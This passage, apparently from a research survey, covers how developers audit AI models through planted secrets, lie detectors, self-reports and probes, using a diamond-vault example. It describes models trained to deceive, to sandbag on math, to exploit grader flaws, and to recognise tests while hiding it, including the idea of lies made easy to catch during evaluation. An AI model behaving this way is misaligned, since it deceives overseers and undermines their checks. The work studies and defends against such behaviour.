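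An auditor who can't list the possible answers can ask the same question 20 times and count how often the most common answer appears. In one example, an oracle's stated confidence was 100% for both a right and a wrong answer, but the right answer came up in 75% of the samples and the wrong one in 10%. When Bauer and colleagues kept only answers on which at least 8 of 10 samples agreed, accuracy rose from 47% to 94%, but only 19% of the cases passed. For a safety criterion, the other 81% would have to count as unknown, and therefore as failures.

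Yes-or-no questions need particular care because an oracle may favor one answer. On a test for sycophancy, one oracle was 50% accurate because it tended to answer "no" to everything. The probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" still separated the two kinds of case fairly well, with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) guards against a similar bias by asking an oracle whether a model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment, then repeating the question with the options reversed, because an oracle may favor the option it read last.

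### Testing with planted secrets

Several of these tests use models from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, a benchmark in which researchers know each secret because they planted it. Some models hint at a secret word, some follow an encoded instruction, and some tailor their advice to a user's gender.

The researchers first confirmed that the models had learned their secrets. For example, they asked a model to give hints about any word it liked and checked whether it chose the secret one. Without this step, a failure to find a secret could mean there was nothing to find. They also applied the same reading methods to the original model, which had not been taught any secret. There, the methods gave an auditor little or no help, except with the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode.

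The benchmark also shows how planting a fact in a model can make a test too easy. In an earlier draft, the training data for the secret word and the user's gender contained no unrelated conversations. This biased the models' activations so strongly toward the secret that methods for reading them looked unrealistically good. The researchers corrected this by adding ten times as much ordinary data.

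Reading activations also worked better when the model was answering ordinary questions that required its secret than when it was asked about the secret directly. A model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations may not contain it. In the vault, the best time to read the AI's activations would be while it is making a plan that depends on where the diamond is.

These secrets are simple and come from a single round of fine-tuning. Facts that a model picks up gradually over long training may be more spread out and harder to read, so success on the benchmark is a minimum requirement.

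### Accepting a translation

Before relying on a translator for a particular fact, a developer can put it through four tests:

1. **Planted facts.** Stage pairs of episodes that differ only in the fact of interest, such as whether the diamond is still behind a faked image. As with a reporter, first confirm that the model has registered the difference, then check whether the translation is right in both episodes.
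2. **Interventions.** Copy the relevant activations from the theft episode into the other one. The translation should change from "safe" to "gone", and so should any behavior that depends on the diamond. If only the translation changes, the translator is probably reading something the model doesn't use.
3. **A second method.** Compare the translation with evidence that doesn't come from the same training labels, such as a probe fitted to staged thefts or a search of the training data. Two autoencoders that started from the same summaries could share the same mistakes.
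4. **A control trained on false labels.** Train a second translator in the same way, but with false summaries or with "safe" and "gone" exchanged in the answers. Put it through the other tests and disregard any result that it matches.

The false-label control would have exposed the weakness of the reconstruction score at once, because both Qwen autoencoders scored about equally well on reconstruction. This control complements the random-network control, which can't show whether the words are true.

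Developers should plant more facts when more depends on the answer. They need about 150 pairs to distinguish a translator that is right 60% of the time from one that guesses. To support an error rate below 1 in 10,000, the limit in the RobotCorp example, they would need about 30,000 independent tests without an error. Few developers could stage that many thefts, so a translation can usually be only one part of such a safety case.

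A translator's test results also stop being valid when the target model changes. In Dingeto's experiments, the accuracy of probes fitted to a model fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training, although the model still contained the information. A correction that needed no new labels restored their accuracy, but someone first had to notice the failure. A developer should therefore keep some planted facts aside and repeat the tests after every update.

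## Testing what a model says about itself against known facts

A developer who can't reliably translate a model's activations may ask the model directly. A criterion for the vault's AI could require it to say that it knows of no theft and would report one. Developers can test such answers with planted facts, much as they test a translator. The designer first has to decide what counts as a good answer, and the usual standard, honesty, leaves a lot uncovered.

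### Honesty as agreement between statement and belief

*Truthful AI* (2021) distinguishes truthfulness, which means stating only what is true, from honesty, which means stating what one believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty and accuracy separately. The model answers a factual question under a prompt that pressures it to mislead, then under a neutral prompt, and the benchmark treats the neutral answer as the model's belief. Comparing the pressured answer with the belief measures honesty, and comparing the belief with the correct answer measures accuracy.

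Suppose a thief has taken the diamond:

| The AI believes | The AI's statement | Honest? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gone | "Gone" | Yes | Yes |
| Gone | "Safe" | No | No |
| Safe | "Safe" | Yes | No |
| Safe | "Gone" | No | Yes |

An AI that wrongly believes a diamond is safe in its vault passes an honesty criterion when it says so, even if the vault is empty. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a paranoid person, whose false statements can be honest. Training that penalizes mismatches between what a model believes and what it says can also cause false beliefs, because it can remove a mismatch by changing the belief instead of the statement.

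The wording of the question matters too. An AI that gives a 60% chance to "safe" and 40% to "gone" can honestly answer "safe" when someone asks which is more likely. Asking for the probability would reveal that something may be wrong.

### Deciding what a model believes

An honesty test can also fail because the tester has mismeasured what the model believes. In the MASK procedure, a model that gives the same false answer to both prompts looks honest. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as what it consistently answers as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. The paper samples five answers to each question and drops the question if they disagree with the known truth. This is reasonable for general knowledge, but if only the model knows a secret, the tester has no known truth to compare its answers with, so the belief label is another self-report.

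A later answer may also fail to show what the model believed earlier. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses a guessing game in which a model is supposed to have a secret concept in mind. Researchers asked the model at different turns which concept it had chosen and treated changes in its answer as changes in its belief. But the model may never have chosen a concept, and each answer may show only which one it favored when asked.

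*Telling FIBS* (2026) avoids some of these difficulties by looking for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, without trying to establish an intent to deceive. In some cases the conversation shows what the model must know, so its belief doesn't need to be tested separately. For example, the vault's AI might read a log that records the theft and then state that the diamond is safe. Looking only for knowing falsehoods leaves out statements that are true but misleading, such as "the camera shows the diamond".

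### Accuracy and the right cause

A self-report may be accurate by luck. Suppose the vault's AI describes itself as loyal because it has read many stories about loyal AI guards. If it happens to be loyal, the description is correct, but it would stay the same if further training made the AI disloyal.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) use the word "introspection" only for a model's reports about itself that meet two requirements. A report must match what the model does, which they call faithfulness, and it must arise from the process it describes, which they call grounding.

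Researchers tested whether models can accurately report their own preferences by using models with planted preferences. In one example, a model chooses washing machines for a character called Gregor Samsa, who gives a fixed weight to each of five attributes, including noise and price. Training showed the model which machine to choose, but not the weights. The researchers then worked out from the model's choices how heavily it weighted each attribute, asked it for those weights in a separate conversation, and correlated its answers with the weights they had worked out.

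A 32-billion-parameter model learned to choose according to the planted weights long before it could describe its choices accurately. At step 1,000 of training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the weights, but its reports correlated at only about 0.25 with its choices. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also chose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

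In the blinded test, the researchers tried to tell faithful models from unfaithful ones without reading their reports. They added small sets of trainable weights, called adapters, to the early and late versions of the large model, and taught each adapter the preferences of one new character. This gave 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, with only one faithful model in each pair. For every model, they estimated how much each part of the adapter contributed to choosing and how much to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were. A similarity of 1 means the patterns are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

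The average was 0.34 for faithful models and 0.08 for unfaithful ones. In the faithful models, layer 38 mattered most for both reporting and choosing. In the unfaithful ones, layer 38 mattered most for reporting, but layer 49 mattered most for choosing. This fits the researchers' suggestion that a model can describe a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for its existing language machinery to use.

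The scores of faithful and unfaithful models overlap too much to certify a single model as faithful. If the scores were normally distributed with the standard deviations that Atkinson and colleagues report (0.26 and 0.10), a cutoff of 0.35 would wrongly accept fewer than 1% of the unfaithful models but reject about half of the faithful ones. A high score also wouldn't show that a model's report is true, because a grounded report can still convey a false belief. All the faithful models in this comparison came from the late version and all the unfaithful ones from the early version, so some of the difference in scores may come from the versions.

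### Lie detectors and verified beliefs

A lie detector is meant to recognize a false statement from signs such as the model's activations. To test one, researchers need models they know are lying. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) surveyed seven families of open models that developers had trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it or produce the words automatically.

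Cooney and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, built 13 new models that reason in writing before they answer. One type deliberately does badly on mathematics questions in English but not in other languages. Another has a planted belief about the user's gender but denies knowing it. The researchers kept only answers whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief. Because training had included such reasoning, they also tested two types of model on unfamiliar tasks that depended on the belief indirectly. For example, a model that believes the user is a woman should choose feminine endings when it translates her sentence into French. The gender models built on Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6 used the planted gender in 60% and 78% of such cases, and the mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of disguised problems.

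They then compared detectors on these models and on models that a prompt had told to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5:

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the activations of the answer (Apollo) | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Pattern of replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

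A fourth detector, another language model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on trained lies. It had an advantage because the researchers had chosen cases where the reasoning revealed the lie. They describe this circularity as hard to avoid. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a kind of lie detection, so tests contain only lies that somebody can detect.

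Part of the drop comes from the detectors' thresholds. Each detector in the table flags an answer only if its score exceeds a threshold that 1% of ordinary answers exceed. The Apollo probe still tended to score lies higher than honest answers (0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance), but too few lies crossed the threshold. A developer with some verified lies from the same model could set a better threshold, but this helps little with a model whose lies nobody has yet found.

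All four detectors were better at detecting prompted lies in more capable models, across 31 models with up to a trillion parameters. This trend is hopeful, but Cooney and colleagues have no comparable evidence for trained lies. They conclude that detectors may help as one auditing tool among several, but that current ones can't support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that the model believes it has this goal".

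Their results for Llama 3.3 70B, the base of many earlier test models, show the danger of using self-reports as labels. The ordinary version, with no planted secret, answered "yes" when asked whether it had a hidden objective. It also reported traits it had not been trained to have, such as inventing citations or promoting itself, in 17.5% to 20% of questions about each trait. Two Qwen models did so in 0% to 2.5%. If researchers treat Llama's "yes" as proof of a hidden goal, a detector that correctly finds none will look wrong.

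### Descriptions that would fit any model

A safety criterion might depend on a model's predictions of its own behavior. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested such predictions on nine behavioral evaluations with nine models, three of them in two versions. For example, they measured how often a model gives up a correct answer in each school subject when a user objects, and compared these rates with the model's predictions.

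When models had only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves barely correlated with their behavior (0.04). Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. When they saw the same questions but were asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do, it was 0.28. The average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated with a given model's behavior at 0.35. So the answers contain some information, but it seems to be about AI assistants as a group.

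Similarity between the models does not fully explain their poor self-predictions. In some evaluations they did behave nearly alike, which left little individual behavior to predict. But self-predictions were still poor in others, such as tests of whether an agent follows company policy, where most of the measurable variation was specific to the model.

The one consistent effect of mentioning the model itself was that, on evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A model's statement that it would not steal the diamond is therefore weak reassurance. The larger models in the study, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were not detectably better at describing themselves, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a small improvement.

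Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models, each on records of its own behavior. The models got better at predicting the behavior in those records, but the training changed how they behaved, so each one partly described how it had behaved before the training.

### When reports and conduct come apart

Self-reports could still be useful if they changed whenever conduct changed. *Representational Control Over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined this in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers used steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations. They applied the same steering while the model filled in personality questionnaires and while it played games of risk. In one game, the player keeps turning over cards for a reward until a bad card ends the round.

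The researchers built some directions from descriptions of risk-loving people and others from the model's own choices in the games. They expressed each effect as a multiple of the typical spread produced by random directions:

| Source of the direction | Effect on play | Effect on questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 0.7 | 6.6 |
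| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Only effects above about 3.5 counted as real. By that standard, each kind of direction changed one outcome and left the other nearly unchanged. Directions built from direct instructions to take risks seemed to change both, but only 32% of their effect on play remained after the researchers removed cues such as a preference for larger numbers.

The directions that changed reports were almost at right angles to those that changed play, so the researchers could combine one of each. With matching signs, the combination moved reports and play the same way in 91% of cases. With one sign reversed, it moved them opposite ways in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model, so a model could describe itself as more cautious while playing more recklessly.

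These results show that very little inside these models prevents their self-reports from diverging from their behavior, but because steering is an artificial intervention, they don't show how often ordinary training makes the two diverge. If developers adjust the vault's AI until it gives reassuring answers to a questionnaire, they should check its plans again, because the adjustment may have changed only the answers.

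### What a rating measures

In some evaluations, a model rates an internal state with a number. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared such ratings with probe readings for four states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity) in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. At each turn of 100 conversations per model, they read the probe before asking for a rating from 0 to 9 and again as the model began its answer.

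The question moved the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from the reading at the same point after an ordinary next message. A question about the length of the last reply moved it just as far. In the cases where rating and probe agreed, the reading before the question explained an average of 2.0% of the variation in ratings, while the reading after it explained 13.6%. The rating is therefore a poor measure for a criterion about the state before the question.

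The ratings had some basis in the model's internal states. Pushing a model's activations along a probe's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But only 9 of the 32 combinations had a rating that was most closely related to the state being asked about, so a low rating for "focus" might reflect low interest instead.

The probes may measure the states imperfectly, and the probe reading taken after the question comes from the same computation that produces the rating, so some agreement between them is to be expected. The models also had to answer without reasoning first. Even so, a developer should read the activations before asking anything and include an irrelevant question as a control.

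### Where self-reports have helped

An unreliable report can be very useful to an auditor looking for a hidden behavior, because it is often easy to check. If the report is that the model invents citations, the auditor can ask the model for some and look them up.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) gives the best evidence for this use. An introspection adapter is trained to make a model describe behaviors it has learned. The adapter was tested on models unlike those used to train it, including some trained not to disclose their behavior. On AuditBench, a collection of models with planted behaviors, an automated investigator identified those behaviors more successfully with the adapter than with any other tool compared, including tools that read activations. Trained self-reports can evidently reveal information that ordinary questions miss. But they are still self-reports, and success with planted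 behaviors doesn't guarantee that they will be correct about other kinds.

Training can also improve a model's predictions about itself. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tests models on questions such as whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. In one case, a misleading sentence changed GPT-5.5's answer to an arithmetic problem from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials, yet the model predicted its answer would stay the same.

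A raw score on such questions can mislead, because a model whose answer changes after only 5% of edits can score 95% by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple rule that uses only the overall rates. By this stricter measure, reinforcement learning improved three families of open models on tests drawn from datasets excluded from training. The improvement carried over to some new kinds of question but not reliably to all.

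The improved models did not consistently predict themselves better than other models did. A Qwen model could predict a Llama model's behavior better than the Llama model could, although a self-prediction advantage did appear in a comparison between a Qwen model and GPT-OSS-20B. The gain may therefore come from better general knowledge of language models. Its source matters little to an auditor who only needs correct predictions. In preliminary trials, people probing a model's safeguards got some useful ideas to test from self-reports, but the benefit was small and depended on the setting.

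*Telling FIBS* is also favorable to probes. It reports that looking only for knowing falsehoods still catches many of the most important kinds of misconduct. Its result may be more positive partly because it uses different cases, since a falsehood that contradicts the conversation is easier to label than one that contradicts a private belief.

### When a model recognizes the test

All these checks assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere. A model that recognizes a test might confess to planted facts and hide real ones. Cooney and colleagues add that such a model could make its lies easy to detect while lie detectors are being evaluated, and tell subtler ones afterward.

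Developers often estimate a model's awareness of being tested by counting how often it mentions this in its reasoning, but a falling count may not mean that awareness has fallen. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AI Security Institute figures showing that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. When the institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Those later answers could overstate awareness, because the question may prompt a suspicion that the model didn't have before.

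This model organism was designed to provide a label for each prompt, showing whether the model believes it is being evaluated, without asking the model. Qwen3.5-27B was trained on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training taught the model to stop discussing tests in its reasoning while still adding the sign.

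When told in its prompt only that it belonged to this family, the model added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on a multiple-choice exam but to 5.0% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Also telling the model that this was an evaluation raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3%. Telling it that this was not an evaluation lowered the rate to below 1% on every benchmark where the researchers tried this. The model clearly adds the sign in response to the idea of evaluation, at least for prompts that resemble those in training.

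The researchers then tried to predict the sign from the activations before it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the best linear probe had a median score of 0.66 across four benchmarks, and the best activation oracle had 0.63. The Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an activation makes more likely, reached 0.72. None of these methods is good enough to certify that a model did not recognize a test.

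The sign is an imperfect label, which may explain some of the failures. It tended to appear on prompts where the original model had remarked on an exam-like question (a correlation of 0.42), but not where the model had suspected that someone was testing its intentions (−0.09). A staged theft would probably raise the suspicion that someone is testing the model's intentions, so this experiment provides little evidence about whether a probe could detect that suspicion.

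Studies also disagree about how much recognizing a test affects a model's behavior. In some, making a model more or less aware that it was being tested changed how safely it behaved, while another found at most small effects in open reasoning models. Without a reliable detector, a developer can present the same planted facts in more and less obvious tests. If the model is less honest when the tests are harder to recognize, its results on the obvious ones are too optimistic.

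### Scoring a self-report

Cooney and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.3 70B with a planted objective, which was to exploit flaws in the models that grade its answers. They asked it yes-or-no questions about its goals. Of the 21 questions in their published results, 11 concerned things that were true of the planted objective. The model admitted to 3 of these (27%) and denied 8. One answer to the other 10 questions could not be scored. Of the remaining 9, the model answered 8 correctly and gave one false confession (11%), that it wanted to take over the world.

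The ordinary Llama model, which did not have the planted objective, answered "yes" to 4 of the same 11 questions. A confession was therefore no evidence of the objective. Without this control, the result from the model with the objective would have looked slightly better than guessing.

The next example uses invented numbers to show what error rate an audit can bear. A developer stages 400 episodes in the vault and asks the AI about the diamond after each one:

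| | AI answers "gone" | AI answers "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond gone (200 episodes) | 180 | 20 |
| Diamond in place (200 episodes) | 10 | 190 |

The AI reports 90% of thefts and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other episodes. Suppose it then handles 1,000 episodes a day for 90 days, and one in 10,000 involves a theft. The developer should expect 9 thefts, of which the AI reports about 8, along with about 4,500 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 560 is real. If a guard can investigate 16 alarms a day, the false-alarm rate has to fall from 5% to about 1.6% for the guard to investigate them all.

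This AI is useful as a source of leads because it exposes most thefts, but it is far too unreliable to be the only basis for a safety criterion. With 0.9 missed thefts expected over the period, the chance of at least one is about 59%. To keep that chance below 1 in 10,000, the limit in the RobotCorp example, the AI could miss no more than about one theft in 90,000. Adding an independent scale that misses 1% of thefts would reduce the chance that any theft gets past both to about 0.9%, provided that they don't fail for the same reasons. This is a large improvement, but it is still 90 times the limit.

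The 90% figure may be too high. Suppose the AI recognized 100 of the staged thefts as tests and reported every one, but reported only 80 of the 100 it took to be real. The total is still 180 out of 200, but in real use the AI would miss 20% of thefts instead of 10%. The developer should score the most and least obvious tests separately and base the audit on the worse result.
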